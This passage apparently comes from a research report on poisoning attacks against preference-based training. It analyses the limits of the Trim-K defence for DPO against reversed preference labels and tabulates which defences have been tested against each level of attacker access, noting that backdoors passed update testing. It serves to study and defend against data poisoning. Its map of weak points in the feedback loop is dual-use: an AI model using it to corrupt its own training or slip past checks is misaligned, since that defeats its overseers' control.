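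Removing honest data also changes the model, and the theorem's limit includes that effect. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons, *K* is 50, the 50 largest effects are 0.2 each and the next largest is 0.05. Without the defence, 50 reversals can shift the average gradient by at most 50 × 0.2 / 1,000 = 0.010. With Trim-K, the surviving reversals can shift it by at most 0.0026, but the limit on the effect of trimming adds 0.0125, for a total of about 0.015. The limit an operator can calculate for Trim-K is never lower than the one for undefended DPO, because the trimming term already includes the full effect of the removed comparisons. Trim-K may still do better in practice, since the actual effect of trimming can be much smaller than its limit.

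Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels reversed, using KL divergence to measure how far the resulting model differed from a cleanly trained one. Trimming reduced the difference from 0.155 to 0.018 when the attack reversed the comparisons with the largest effects. This is the most favourable case for Trim-K, because the attacker altered the kind of comparison it removes. Against an attack aimed at a chosen target, adding trimming to a penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced the difference only from 0.130 to 0.118. At smaller attack budgets, the defence sometimes did more damage than the attack. The guarantee also fails if the operator underestimates *K*, and it doesn't extend to large language models.

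### Which pairings researchers have tested

In the table, "tested" means an experiment measured the defence, or a close equivalent, against an attack at that access level. "Argued" means the case for the defence rests on reasoning or related results. Knowledge of the scorer has no row because it affects the loop only when combined with write access.

| What the attacker controls | Update testing | Limits per source | Several scorers | Signatures and records of origin | Proved guarantee |
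|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Tested: reduced some attacks, but backdoors passed | Argued | Argued | Argued: records help with repair | None |
| Text that poses as a score | Argued | Argued | No help | Argued: software must do the checking | None |
| Votes and preference labels | Tested: a general exam missed the attack | Argued | Argued: several annotators per item | Argued | Proved and tested for simple models |
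| The reward signal | Argued | No help if there is one source | Argued: proposed by Zhao and colleagues | Argued: stops changes in transit | None for control of every score |
| Stored records | Argued | Tested: small pilot by Chen and colleagues | Argued | Argued | None |
| Pages and tools the agent uses | Tested: partial success for Noor and Jiang | Argued | Little help if the answers are correct | Argued | None |
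| The starting model | Argued: weak if the behaviour is rare | No help | Little help | Argued | None |
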